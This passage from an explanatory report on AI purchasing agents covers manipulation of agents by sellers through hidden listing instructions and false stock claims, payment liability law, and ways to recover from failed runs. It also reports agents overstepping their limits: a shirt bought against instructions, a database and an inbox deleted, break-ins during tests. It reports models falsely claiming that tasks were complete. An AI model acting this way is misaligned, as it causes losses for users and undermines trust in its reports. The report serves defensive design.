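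The first two attacks depend on instructions hidden in the listing, which developers can train a model to distrust. The third uses a false statement of fact, for example about whether the cheaper product is still available, and a human buyer might well believe it too. This attack worked on all 17 Google models tested and 41% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 1.2% of the time on Claude Opus 5, which tended to check availability with the seller or suggest something else.

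Google's consumer assistant rejected the false statement in all eight trials when testers pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all 12 trials when the assistant fetched it from a web page. A purchasing agent gets nearly all its product information from pages it fetches. Google accepted the report about payment methods as a bug of moderate severity, but the attack still worked when Louck and colleagues wrote their paper.

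### Tying the purchase to the request

Their defence, A-VIP, doesn't try to decide whether a product description is honest. It treats the signed request as a limit on what the agent may do, and ordinary code checks each step against it:

1. **Payment details.** The agent can't name the customer whose payment methods it wants. The wallet identifies the customer from the login and issues a single-use token tied to one basket and one seller.
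2. **Basket.** The software saves the listing as the agent saw it. It rejects the basket if an item or unit price differs from that record, the quantity exceeds the request, the total doesn't add up, or the money would go to a different seller.
3. **Extra spending.** If the request has no budget and the basket contains something dearer than the cheapest product that fits, the software asks the customer to confirm.

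The first two steps stopped the first two attacks without rejecting any legitimate purchases in the tests. A filter that looked for suspicious text raised false alarms in 12% of cases in one demanding test, and it missed 79% of the basket attacks when attackers reworded their instructions.

The basket check cannot detect the third attack, because the agent buys a real product at its displayed price. The check accepted all 68 baskets that the attack produced. The spending rule flagged all 68. Among legitimate requests for a more expensive product, it also flagged all 16 that stated no budget, but none of the eight that stated one.

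A stated budget spares the customer these interruptions, but a dishonest seller can still steer the agent to a more expensive product within that budget. If the manager's mandate allows $200 and false information persuades the agent to buy $195 gloves instead of the $150 ones, the purchase passes the spending rule. A limit of $165 would stop it. The rule also does not catch a seller who promotes an inferior product at the lowest price, and it helps only if the customer reads the question before approving.

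### Checks the buyer can add

The example company can apply the same ideas without waiting for suppliers to adopt AP2. It can start by turning the manager's message into a short form with fields for the product, material, size, boxes, gloves per box, latest delivery date and acceptable substitutes. The manager confirms the form when signing the mandate. The form should also show whether the agent may buy or only search, which would have exposed the misunderstanding over Fowler's eggs. The form won't catch a mistake in the manager's own request or a requirement with no field, such as powder-free gloves, and managers may confirm it out of habit.

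Separate code can then compare the basket with the form just before action 9, the payment. It would reject eggs that nobody requested or an order for 800 boxes instead of 8. The code needs the final total, which websites don't always show. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) gives the example of a resort whose page includes a mandatory charge in the room rate but doesn't mention tax, so an agent can't tell whether the stay fits the budget. If the total is missing, the code should refer the order to a person. The code can't verify that the supplier's listing is true.

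A list of approved suppliers stops payments to strangers. Louck and colleagues applied this and other checks to successful attacks on 27 models:

| Change to the purchase | Successful attacks | Check that rejected all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Payment goes to a different seller | 634 | List of approved payees |
| Final price is higher than displayed | 534 | Limit set at the displayed price |
| Basket includes an extra item at no extra charge | 597 | Comparison with the saved listing |
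| Agent chooses a dearer product | 567 | Tight spending limit |

AP2 already supports the payee list and the spending limit, but the sample agent in the main experiments used neither. A payee list can't protect the company from an approved supplier that misdescribes its goods. On a marketplace, the approved name may belong to the platform rather than the business that sends the gloves, so the list should name individual sellers wherever the marketplace identifies them.

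Finally, the company can ask suppliers to wait two hours before packing an order, and can send the manager a summary as soon as the agent pays. If reading a summary takes as long as signing a mandate, this costs another $200 a month. With the 99.9% agent, catching half of the 24 failed orders in time would save up to $720. The delay won't help if the manager is away, the goods are downloads or the workshop needs the gloves that afternoon. Because the payment has already gone through, a refund still depends on the supplier's cancellation terms.

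## Who bears the loss when an agent buys or pays wrongly

When an agent buys the wrong thing and the shop refuses a refund, the customer, the bank or card issuer, or the company that provides the agent bears the loss. In the United States it is usually the customer, because the customer gave the agent access to the money. But lawmakers wrote the current rules for people and simpler software, and it isn't settled how those rules apply to an agent that disobeys a clear instruction.

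### One shirt, three accurate records

In Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it* (2026), Aashis Luitel, who teaches AI at the University of the Cumberlands, describes a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, and the customer disputes the charge.

| | What its record shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
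| Agent provider | The instruction not to buy | Whether the shop knew of the instruction |
| Shop | An order through the customer's account | What the customer asked the agent to do |
| Payment service | The charge | What the customer asked the agent to do |

All three records can be accurate. The customer forbade the purchase, but the order still came through the customer's account. Matching the records can also be difficult, because the shop may recognise the provider but not the particular agent, and the payment service may list the same customer under a different number.

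The shop often relies on an access token, a piece of data that lets an application use a customer's account. The customer may have approved this access weeks before asking the agent only to search, and the token still works at that point. The agent provider doesn't pass the ban on buying to the shop, so the shop can't apply it.

Luitel argues that settling such disputes would take five kinds of evidence:

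1. **A link between the customer, the agent and the task.** The provider signs a record that identifies all three.
2. **Limits for this task.** The provider turns the request into rules, such as searching for 15 minutes and buying nothing, and the customer approves them. The provider also keeps the original request in case the rules misstate it.
3. **A link between the companies' records.** A random reference number for the task appears in every company's records.
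4. **A check before each action.** The shop compares the purchase with the signed limits and refuses it if they forbid buying.
5. **Records that reveal later changes.** Each company stores its records in a form that exposes tampering.

The check at the shop would have prevented the purchase. The other measures mainly help people work out afterwards what happened, and AP2's mandates and receipts provide some of the evidence for this. But Luitel notes that AP2 doesn't determine who bears the loss or how long companies must keep their records.

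The provider's record already shows that the agent disobeyed, so better evidence alone wouldn't settle the shirt dispute. The customer needs a legal right to a refund, either from the shop under contract law or from the bank under payment law.

### Whether the order binds the customer

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), under which software can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the purchase. The law's official comments treat such software as a tool with no will of its own, and derive the intention to buy from its "programming and use". The US law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* concludes that responsibility appears to fall on the user by default.

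That reasoning works well for a script that reorders gloves when stocks run low. With an AI agent, one company does most of the programming and someone else uses the agent, and their interests may differ. Proskauer gives the example of a developer that steers purchases to a partner shop at the user's expense.

The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts made by software, provided that the software's action is "legally attributable" to the person it would bind. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, this leaves courts room to decide when attribution is appropriate. A customer who told the agent "do not buy" has a better argument against attribution than one who asked for "a good hotel in New York" and disliked the price.

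UETA also has a rule on errors, which West Virginia Code's *Effect of change or error* reproduces. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with a shop's automated system can cancel if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must report the mistake promptly, return the goods as instructed and not have benefited from them. But this rule only protects people from their own typing errors. In the shirt case, the customer's software made the mistake, so the customer has to rely on the general law of mistake.

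Another part of the rule could help the example company if it has agreed with its supplier that the supplier will confirm any order above 100 boxes with the company's finance department. Suppose the agent orders 800 boxes instead of 8, and the supplier ships them without confirming. The company may be able to cancel if it followed its side of the procedure and the confirmation would have revealed the error. Without such an agreement, it could still argue that the supplier had reason to recognise an order 100 times the usual size as a mistake. Neither argument is certain to succeed, so a written right to cancel would be safer.

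### Whether the bank must return the money

For credit cards, the main US rule is Regulation Z. *Special credit card provisions* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014) defines unauthorised use as use by someone without "actual, implied, or apparent authority", from which the cardholder receives no benefit. Federal law limits the cardholder's liability for such use to $50. The difficulty for the shirt buyer is apparent authority. A customer who saves a card with a shop and gives the agent access to the account makes the agent look authorised, whatever instructions the customer gave it privately.

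Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. Its definition of an unauthorized payment, quoted in Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers*, requires only that the payer lacked *actual* authority. But it excludes payments by a person to whom the customer gave the card or other means of access, unless the customer has told the bank that this person is no longer authorized to make payments.

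Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a customer who lets a family member or co-worker make payments is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given. The customer remains liable for further payments until they tell the bank that the person is no longer authorized. If this rule applies to AI agents, the shirt buyer bears the loss even with perfect proof of the instruction.

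It isn't clear that the rule does apply, because it refers to a "person" and an AI agent isn't one. There are at least three ways to interpret the purchase:

| Interpretation | Who pays for the shirt under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| The agent is the customer's tool, so the customer made the payment | The customer |
| The agent's provider is a person who exceeded the authority given | The customer, until the bank receives notice |
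| The customer authorised searching only, so nobody authorised the payment | The bank, subject to the customer's share |

The first two fit the existing rules more easily, and both favour the bank. In August 2026 a federal appeals court treated Perplexity's shopping assistant as the user's tool, but that case was about access to Amazon's computers, not liability for payments.

Even if a payment counts as unauthorised, the customer may bear part of it. *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, limits the customer's share to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering it is missing, and to $500 after that. A customer who doesn't report an unauthorised payment within 60 days after the bank sends the statement can also be liable for later ones. These limits matter more if an agent empties an account than if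 it makes one small purchase.

It is clearer who bears the loss when the customer completes the purchase, because rules on unauthorised payments don't protect a customer who approves a basket without noticing an unwanted item. Matt Smith's basket contained 72 eggs he hadn't requested, and a message from the agent, quoted by Landymore, indicates that he had checked out the basket himself.

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank can't prove consent just by showing that someone used the correct card or password. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, provided the customer reports it without undue delay and within 13 months.

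This wording favours the shirt buyer more than the US rules do, because the customer expressly refused to buy. But the bank could argue that the customer had agreed to let the agent pay, or had been grossly negligent in giving it the login details. Gross negligence can make the customer liable for the whole loss. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes liability for agents' purchases as unresolved. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the UK Treasury is consulting on payment rules that would cover agents.

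European consumers may not need to establish who is liable for an agent's wrong purchase, because they can return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the postage. This right would cover an ordinary shirt, but not one made to measure.

### Businesses have less protection

The example company can't count on the same rights as a consumer:

| | Consumer | Business |
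|---|---|---|
| US credit card, unauthorised use | Liability limited to $50 | The same limit, but a business with ten or more employee cards can agree to different terms |
| US credit card, billing errors | Procedure set by Regulation Z | The card issuer's own rules |
| US bank account | Regulation E | The bank's contract and state commercial law |
| EU and UK payments | Full statutory protection | Larger businesses can agree to give up parts of it |
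| EU and UK online purchases | 14 days to return most goods | No general right to return goods |

CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* confirms that the rule on unauthorised credit card use also applies to business cards. For other errors, such as a wrong amount, BankersOnline's *Billing Error Claims for Business Card Accounts* (2019) refers businesses to the issuer's rules. Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes.

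If the purchasing agent wrongly buys latex gloves with the company's card, the company is unlikely to recover the money from the card issuer, because it authorised the agent to buy gloves and the supplier delivered what the agent ordered. The company's best protections are the supplier's return terms and a restricted card number, which guards against payments that are too large.

### Who thinks who should pay

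*Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (Bank Underground, 2026), a Bank of England staff blog post, explains that fraud controls and legal certainty rely on payment systems giving the same result for the same input. A bank can check a $200 limit with a fixed rule, but it can't easily judge what a customer meant in a conversation with an agent.

In September 2026, six major banks warned that shopping agents could create new fraud, privacy and payment risks, alongside a set of principles for agent purchases (Ofonagoro, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*, 2026). The banks also say consumers are unsure whether agents are on their side, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

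A panel at The Clearing House's annual conference in November discussed how banks could verify what a customer had delegated. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that one panelist, an enforcement attorney from New York, argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. There is a good case for this, because the provider can improve the agent and spread the cost over many customers. But the rule would need an exception for vague requests and careless approvals, or customers would have less reason to check anything.

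Providers have tended to put the risk on users. Proskauer found that the terms of early agent devices disclaimed responsibility for the devices' actions and required users to cover claims arising from their use. A court may refuse to enforce terms that are hidden or grossly unfair. According to Baker McKenzie, a California law also bars companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was not foreseeable or that the customer was partly to blame.

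Shops can point out that they received a valid order and payment and sent the goods ordered. They are at fault if they misdescribed the product or ignored an agreed check, but it is harder to blame them when an agent fails to follow an instruction the shop never saw.

Card networks have so far put more effort into proving what customers authorised than into paying for mistakes. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. The example company should ask whether this protection covers business cards and agents that the company built itself.

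### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

The bill would require large online platforms to admit registered agents. These agents would have to follow the user's instructions and reasonable expectations, act with ordinary care and keep real-time records. Providers could not use their terms of service to escape these duties. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill would not determine when an agent can bind its user or who pays when the agent acts without authority.

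The June discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) might give the shirt buyer little direct help. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce its duties, and the draft holds a provider responsible for "a pattern or practice" of violations, which one unwanted shirt might not establish. The draft also covers only platforms with more than 50 million US customers, so it would probably not apply to the glove supplier. If the example company ran its own agent, it would count as the provider and owe the duties to itself.

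### What to settle before the agent starts buying

Because the law leaves many questions of liability open, the company should agree with its agent provider and suppliers on who pays for which mistakes. The provider could cover purchases that break an explicit limit, and the company could cover those that result from a manager's faulty request. A supplier could pay if it misdescribes its goods or skips an agreed confirmation. Davis Wright Tremaine also recommends that contracts with agent providers cover security, logging and notice of incidents. A small customer may not get all of these terms, but it will learn which losses it has to bear.

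A provider's promise to pay is worth little if the contract has a low liability cap. If the company pays the provider $1,050 a month and the contract limits compensation to the previous year's fees, the company could recover at most $12,600 of a mistaken $20,000 order, leaving $7,400 uncovered. If the contract also excludes indirect losses, the provider may not have to pay for staff time or rushed replacements, which make up much of the $60 cost of an ordinary failure. The company should ask for a separate, higher cap for unauthorised purchases.

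Insurance might cover the rest, but only if the policy includes the agent's own mistakes. A policy against crime or hacking may pay when an attacker takes over the agent but not when the agent misreads a quantity. The company should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers losses from orders for the wrong goods, payments within the agent's permissions, and manipulation by a seller, and whether it has any exclusion for AI.

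Suppose the policy has a $5,000 deductible. It would pay $15,000 towards the mistaken glove order and nothing towards an ordinary $60 failure. If the company's safeguards limit mistakes that large to one every ten years, the expected payout is $1,500 a year. A premium far above that makes sense only if the company couldn't absorb a $20,000 loss, or if the policy also covers larger risks.

For each order, the company should keep:

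- the manager's original request and the signed form
- the agent's version, instructions and permissions
- the trace, including the product listing as the agent saw it
- the final basket, the payment record and the supplier's terms
- any later messages, refunds and returns

The company needs its own copies of the provider's logs, because the provider may delete them before a dispute begins. US claims over a sale of goods can usually start up to four years after the breach, and contract claims in England up to six years. Four years is therefore a sensible minimum for keeping the copies in the United States, or longer if a dispute is open or tax rules require it.

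Four years of orders would produce 96,000 traces. At 29,000 tokens each, their text would take up only about 11 gigabytes, although screenshots would add much more. Someone should occasionally open an old trace to check that current software can still read it.

The company should also write down who contacts the bank, and how, if an agent starts making purchases it shouldn't. That person must immediately tell the bank that the agent no longer has permission to pay, and get a timestamped written acknowledgement.

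## Containing failures and recovering unfinished work

Contracts and insurance will cover only some of the example company's losses, so the company needs to limit the damage a faulty run can do and repair whatever the run leaves unfinished.

### Limiting the damage in advance

Three failures show what different safeguards can do. Replit's coding agent deleted a database in 2025, and Anthropic's models broke into systems during tests in 2026. In the third case, reported in February 2026 and mentioned by Geambasu and colleagues, an agent deleted its user's entire inbox after the user asked it to remove one confidential message.

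| | Deleted database | Deleted inbox | Break-ins during tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Prevent it, if the agent's login can't delete live data | Limit it to the message the user named | Prevent them, if the agent can't connect to outside systems |
| Separate test and live systems | Prevent it, if the agent works on a copy | Little help, because the task concerns the real inbox | Prevent them, if the separation works |
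| Backup the agent can't reach | Limits the loss to the newest data | Restores most messages | No help, because the damage is to others |
| Circuit breaker | Little help if one command deletes everything | Stops it early, if the agent deletes messages one by one | Stops a run at its first outside connection |

The table doesn't list instructions to the agent as a safeguard because Replit's agent deleted the database despite its instructions. A login without delete permission prevents deletion even when the model ignores its instructions.

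Permissions should also shrink as work passes from one party to the next. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposes letting an agent do only what everyone above it in the chain is allowed to do, and only until the permission expires. Suppose a manager may buy workshop supplies, the purchasing agent may pay approved suppliers, and a sub-agent compares prices. The sub-agent may read catalogues for 15 minutes but can't pay anyone. Under this rule, Amazon's coding agent Kiro would not have had an engineer's full access for a small bug fix.

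Tallam tested the rule on 5,000 randomly generated chains. The software calculated the correct permissions every time and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on more authority than the sender had. Each decision took around 5 to 15 microseconds on average. The test used a simulated agent, so it doesn't show how many real mistakes the check would prevent.

Some actions are harmful only in combination. The purchasing agent may need to read Supplier A's confidential quote and to write to Supplier B, but it shouldn't do both in the same run. Tallam's software can withdraw the permission to send messages outside the company once the agent has read something confidential.

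Backups need a login that the agent doesn't have, or a run that deletes the database could delete the backup too. Backups restore only the company's own records. If the company restores last night's copy of the finance system at the end of a working day, it loses the records of about 95 orders, worth $14,250, which the suppliers will still deliver and charge for. The agent needs to stay off until someone has re-entered those orders, or it would treat the requests as unfilled and buy everything again.

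### When a circuit breaker should trip

A circuit breaker halts an agent automatically when errors, spending or activity pass a threshold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists four triggers: an exhausted budget, a surge in attempts to exceed the agent's permissions, a high rate of tool errors, and unusual behavior.

The threshold determines how often the breaker stops a healthy agent and how quickly it stops a faulty one. Suppose 1% of orders normally end in a visible error, and the breaker trips if 3 orders in a batch of 20 do. A healthy agent will trip it by chance in about 1 batch in 1,000, or about once every ten months at 100 batches a month. If a fault makes half of all orders fail, the breaker trips after six orders on average.

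The same rule reacts slowly to a fault at a single supplier. If a supplier receives a tenth of all orders and every one of those fails, a batch of 20 orders has only about a 37% chance of tripping the breaker. The company should also count errors separately for each supplier and stop using a supplier after, say, three failures in a row. A single attempt to pay an unapproved seller is serious enough to halt the agent.

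An error count misses orders that fail without an error message, such as when latex gloves arrive on time but are the wrong kind. The breaker can also count baskets that don't match the manager's form. Other silent failures have to be found through monitoring.

If the breaker cuts the agent off between the payment at action 9 and the bookkeeping at action 11, it leaves an order half done. The breaker should therefore block new orders and payments but let ordinary software record the payments already made. The model should not be able to reset the breaker.

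Halting an agent is often more drastic than necessary. Tallam lists six ways to intervene: pause, refer the decision to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the proposed action, wait for a condition, or roll back to an earlier state. For example, after three errors with one supplier, the agent could lose permission to pay that supplier but keep searching its catalogue.

### Which actions are safe to repeat

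Recovery depends on what each interrupted action does if the software runs it again, and on whether another action can offset it.

| | Actions in the glove order | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safe to repeat | Reading the request, budget, catalogue and confirmation; logging in; entering the address | Try again |
| Can be compensated | Creating the purchase order; recording the payment | Find out whether the action took effect, then finish or reverse it |
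| Irreversible | Paying, though a refund may offset part of it; e-mailing the manager | Find out whether the action took effect; never repeat it blindly |

Developers can make some actions safe to repeat by wording them differently. If the agent runs "add six boxes to the basket" twice, it gets 12 boxes, but it can repeat "set the quantity to six" and still get six.

In *Rebooting Microreboot*, Bindschaedler (2026) built a similar classification into software that repairs faults in online services. Agents running on GPT-4 could propose only seven kinds of action, such as restarting a service or limiting its traffic. Each kind was labelled restartable, reversible or compensatable. A small trusted program checked every proposal and blocked irreversible actions unless a person authorised them separately.

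In simulation, the share of cases in which agents caused harm fell from 77% to 4%. In tests on running services it was 0%, compared with 90% for agents that could issue any command. These agents restarted services rather than making purchases, and they used GPT-4, which is an old model. But the safety came from the list of permitted actions and the checking program, so a company doesn't need a particular model to copy the design. A company using agents for purchasing could limit the block to the hard-to-recover payments that already need a person's approval.

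### A $150 payment times out

At action 9 the agent submits the order for gloves and the connection drops. The supplier may have taken the $150, may never have received the request, or may still be processing it. The agent sees the same error message in all three cases.

Suppose this happens to 1% of orders, or 20 a month, and the supplier took the money in 12 of them. An agent that always retries makes 12 duplicate payments a month, which tie up $1,800 and cost $720 at $60 per failure. If the agent always gives up instead, 12 payments go unrecorded and 8 managers don't get their goods.

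The best solution is an idempotency key, a unique label on the request that lets the receiver recognise a repeat and act only once:

1. **Create.** The company's software generates a key for this payment and saves it before sending anything.
2. **Send.** The payment request carries the key. The receiving service records the key and takes the payment as one indivisible operation.
3. **Repeat.** After the timeout, the software sends the identical request with the same key.
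4. **Recognise.** If the service already has the key, it returns the first result without charging again. If it doesn't, it treats the request as new and charges once.

Ordinary code should generate the idempotency key, because if a model generates a new one for each attempt, every retry becomes a new purchase. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, also point out that keys expire. If the service deletes them after 24 hours and the agent retries two days later, the company may pay twice. The company can't fix this by keeping its own list of keys, since only the service can refuse a duplicate.

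An ordinary checkout page usually has no field for such a key, so a browser agent often has to rely on a status query. It can check the order history on the supplier's website for the company's purchase order number. If the order is there, the agent reads the confirmation and continues from action 10.

If the order isn't in the supplier's order history, the agent still can't safely pay again right away, because the supplier may be processing the first request or the history may be slow to update. If the supplier guarantees that every payment succeeds or fails within ten minutes and that the order history is at most five minutes behind, the agent can safely pay again only if the order is still missing after 15 minutes. Without such guarantees, the agent can't be certain that the first payment failed, however long it waits.

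If the supplier offers neither a key nor a reliable query, the agent should pass the order to a person. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the handover include the original request, what is known to have happened, what remains uncertain, the work still to do and the permitted next steps. An employee can then phone the supplier. A single-use card number would stop a second charge, but the supplier may still have a second, unpaid order.

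### Simple rules compared with a model's judgment

Zhu and colleagues tested recovery on 37 simulated cases drawn from 20 scenarios, including expired keys, delayed order histories and partly completed batches. A method succeeded if it finished the task safely and the available evidence proved that it had. Stopping immediately succeeded in 2 cases. Two sets of fixed rules each succeeded in 28, as did a method that looked one step ahead and a planner that looked up to six steps ahead. The planner took 9.5 seconds of computing in total, compared with 0.14 seconds for one of the rule sets, and saved almost nothing in simulated fees, so a company can start with fixed rules.

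In one of the cases that all four methods left unproved, the action had succeeded, but there was no query to confirm it, so planning could not have supplied the missing evidence.

Two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, each handled 29 of the cases with and without the planner's advice on the next step. They finished 9 of 58 runs without advice and 30 of 58 with it. Separate software blocked unsafe actions in both conditions, rejecting 317 proposals without advice and 123 with it. The models also wrongly reported a task as complete 218 times without advice and 76 times with it.

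Stronger models would probably do better. The tests involved no real payments, and the planner had a complete list of each service's possible behaviors, which a company rarely has for its suppliers. But the number of false announcements is a good reason to use ordinary code to control whether a payment can be sent again.

### Why a refund doesn't restore the earlier state

Some failures are certain but come too late. The payment succeeds, and an hour later the supplier discovers that it has no gloves. The usual method for such cases is a saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. It is a chain of steps, each paired with a compensation:

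| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Set aside $150 of the department's budget | Release the $150 |
| Create the purchase order | Cancel the purchase order |
| Pay the supplier | Request a refund |

If a later step fails, the software runs the compensations in reverse order. Here it requests the refund, cancels the purchase order and releases the budget.

A refund does not undo all the effects of the order. It may take days to arrive, and the workshop has lost time it could have spent buying elsewhere. The manager may also have planned a job around the promised delivery date. If the company returns the goods, a 10% restocking fee and $12 postage would leave it $27 short on a $150 order. The books should show both the payment and the refund.

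A compensation can fail too. If the refund request times out, the company can't tell whether the refund went through, just as with the payment, and retrying may produce two refunds. The refund therefore needs its own idempotency key.

A compensation can also damage other work. Suppose the agent buys a wall dispenser and a year's supply of refills that fit only that model. Returning only the dispenser for a refund would leave the company with useless refills. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Mnemosyne*, describe software that refuses a compensation if other completed steps still depend on the step it would reverse. The agent would have to return both items or neither.

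### Holding payments until the whole task has been checked

The company needs fewer refunds if it checks everything before paying for anything. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system that does this for agents in general:

1. **Prepare.** The agent changes a private copy of the company's files. Messages, payments and other outside actions wait in a queue.
2. **Validate.** Software examines the whole task, including which information went into each waiting action.
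3. **Release or discard.** If the task passes, the software makes the file changes permanent and sends the queued actions. If it fails, the software discards both.

Suppose a workshop needs gloves, goggles and filters from three suppliers, and each is useless without the others. An ordinary agent might pay for the gloves and goggles before finding that the filters are out of stock. With a queue, the agent fills all three baskets first, so it discovers the filters are missing and stops before paying for anything.

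The queue can't hold every action until the end, because the agent can't record an order number at action 11 until the supplier has issued one. The checks therefore have to happen before action 9 and the bookkeeping after it. Prices and stock can also change while payments are queued. Once the software releases the three payments, one may still fail after the other two have succeeded.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that combined five kinds of risk with nine kinds of existing defence. In one task, a routine-looking helper command secretly changed a sensitive configuration file. An agent without protection completed the harmful action in all 45. Cordon stopped it every time, while the existing defences stopped it in 14 tasks, noticed it too late in 5 and missed it in 26.

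That comparison favours Cordon because its developers designed the tasks around the weakness it addresses. They also tested their own imitations of the other defences one at a time, while a company would normally combine several. A system that blocked everything would also have scored 45 out of 45. Results on ordinary tasks are better evidence that Cordon is usable. The agent scored 90.0% with it and 87.5% without it on τ-bench, and 100% either way on a set of command-line tasks.

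When a person approved every risky action, Cordon modestly increased the average task time, from 25.6 seconds to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval.

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues scripted five failures and checked whether work could resume after a rollback. With Cordon, work could resume in all 15 trials. Two standard commands in Git, the tool programmers use to restore earlier versions of files, left a median of 73 unwanted changes behind, and work could not resume in any trial. Adding a clean-up command allowed work to resume in 12 of 15 trials.

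Cordon can roll back only changes that pass through it, and it can't recall a payment after release. If the system crashes after sending a payment, it resends the payment only if it has evidence that this is safe.

### Automatic compensation

To write a saga by hand, a programmer must know the steps in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, by Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), addresses this by recording every tool call in a log. When a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for another tool that could do the same job. If neither works, it goes through the log backwards and runs the compensation for each completed call. Developers can specify that "cancel flight" reverses "book flight", or RAC can use a language model to identify which tool reverses which.

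Perera and colleagues compared RAC with three alternatives: a plain agent built with LangGraph, a widely used toolkit; the same agent with written instructions on how to recover; and SagaLLM, which has a language model plan the task and its compensations in advance. All used Gemini 2.5 Flash. On three problems with failures that the task description didn't mention, the numbers of successful runs were:

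| | Plain agent | Agent with instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight problem is closest to purchasing, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings after the third one fails. All four methods failed this problem in every run with the stronger GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 solved the permanent breakdowns in all three runs without RAC. Three runs per problem are too few to rank the methods. Perera and colleagues also had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so its results may not reflect what the original could do.

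Two features of RAC would be dangerous for a company that makes payments. If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no lasting effects. Perera and colleagues chose this so that harmless actions such as printing a message wouldn't raise an error, and they acknowledge that it needs more work. In the example, RAC could treat a payment to a supplier as needing no reversal if there were no refund tool. RAC also retries actions after errors that look temporary, such as timeouts, so without an idempotency key it could pay for the gloves twice before attempting a rollback.

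The company can avoid both problems by listing a compensation for every tool that changes anything, or noting that the tool has none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a similar list, so that a circuit breaker can start the rollback without waiting for a person to handle a ticket.

### When going back no longer makes sense

Many toolkits save checkpoints, which are copies of a run's state that the agent can return to. But even an intact checkpoint may not reflect what has happened since it was saved. For example, an agent might compare prices, choose Supplier A, pay, and then discover that the price list was out of date. If it goes back to the comparison, it may choose Supplier B, although the order from Supplier A is already on its way.

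*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for whether an agent can return to a checkpoint. The software must identify exactly which part of the task failed and confirm that the checkpoint belongs to that part. It also checks that no completed later step has used the results being discarded, and that returning wouldn't go back past an action that can't be undone. In the example, the payment has already used the price comparison, so the software blocks the return.

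Yang and colleagues tested DART on navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks in which later work was already final when an earlier part failed. Returning to the start of the failed part did not work in any of the three areas. DART recovered every time and typically repeated one or two actions, while restarting the whole task repeated 16.5 to 29. When no later work depended on the failed part, simpler methods did just as well.

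In one scheduling test, DART succeeded every time, while LangGraph's own checkpoints failed every time. In an audit of 47 recovery attempts, DART had correctly allowed 35 and correctly blocked the other 12. Because the audit covered only 35 allowed attempts, the true share of unsafe attempts among those DART allows could still be as high as about 8%.

DART responds only to visible failures such as errors and timeouts, so it won't notice if the purchasing agent orders latex gloves by mistake. When DART refuses to return to an earlier point in a task, it restarts the whole task. After a payment, this would buy the gloves a second time, although Yang and colleagues describe restarting as always safe. The purchasing agent should hand such cases to a person. DART also requires people to review in advance where each part of a task begins and ends, which is practical for 2,000 similar orders but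 less so for unusual requests.

### Rollback in production software

Research on agents has largely neglected rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that keep information between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back. Even fewer offered a way to undo an outside effect such as a payment.

Tallam thinks current production software falls furthest short of the proposed design on rollback. That judgment comes from a design study, not a survey of products, but the tests of Git and LangGraph support it. Established programs for running business processes, such as AWS Step Functions and Camunda, support sagas, but sagas are hard to apply to agents because an agent's steps aren't fixed in advance and its tools often have no matching actions to undo their effects.

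Tallam also identifies problems that a better toolkit won't solve. Saving the state before every risky action takes more storage as the agent's history grows. When several agents work at once, reversing one agent's action can disrupt another's. For example, if one agent cancels an order to free $150 of budget that a second agent has already counted on, the second agent's records will be wrong.

The company can extend its payment timeout test to see how its own software recovers. A tester cuts the agent's connection just before or just after the payment, then restarts the agent. Either way, there should be one order, one payment and one entry in the books. Cutting the connection during a refund should likewise result in a single refund.

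### Fixed workflows or improvisation

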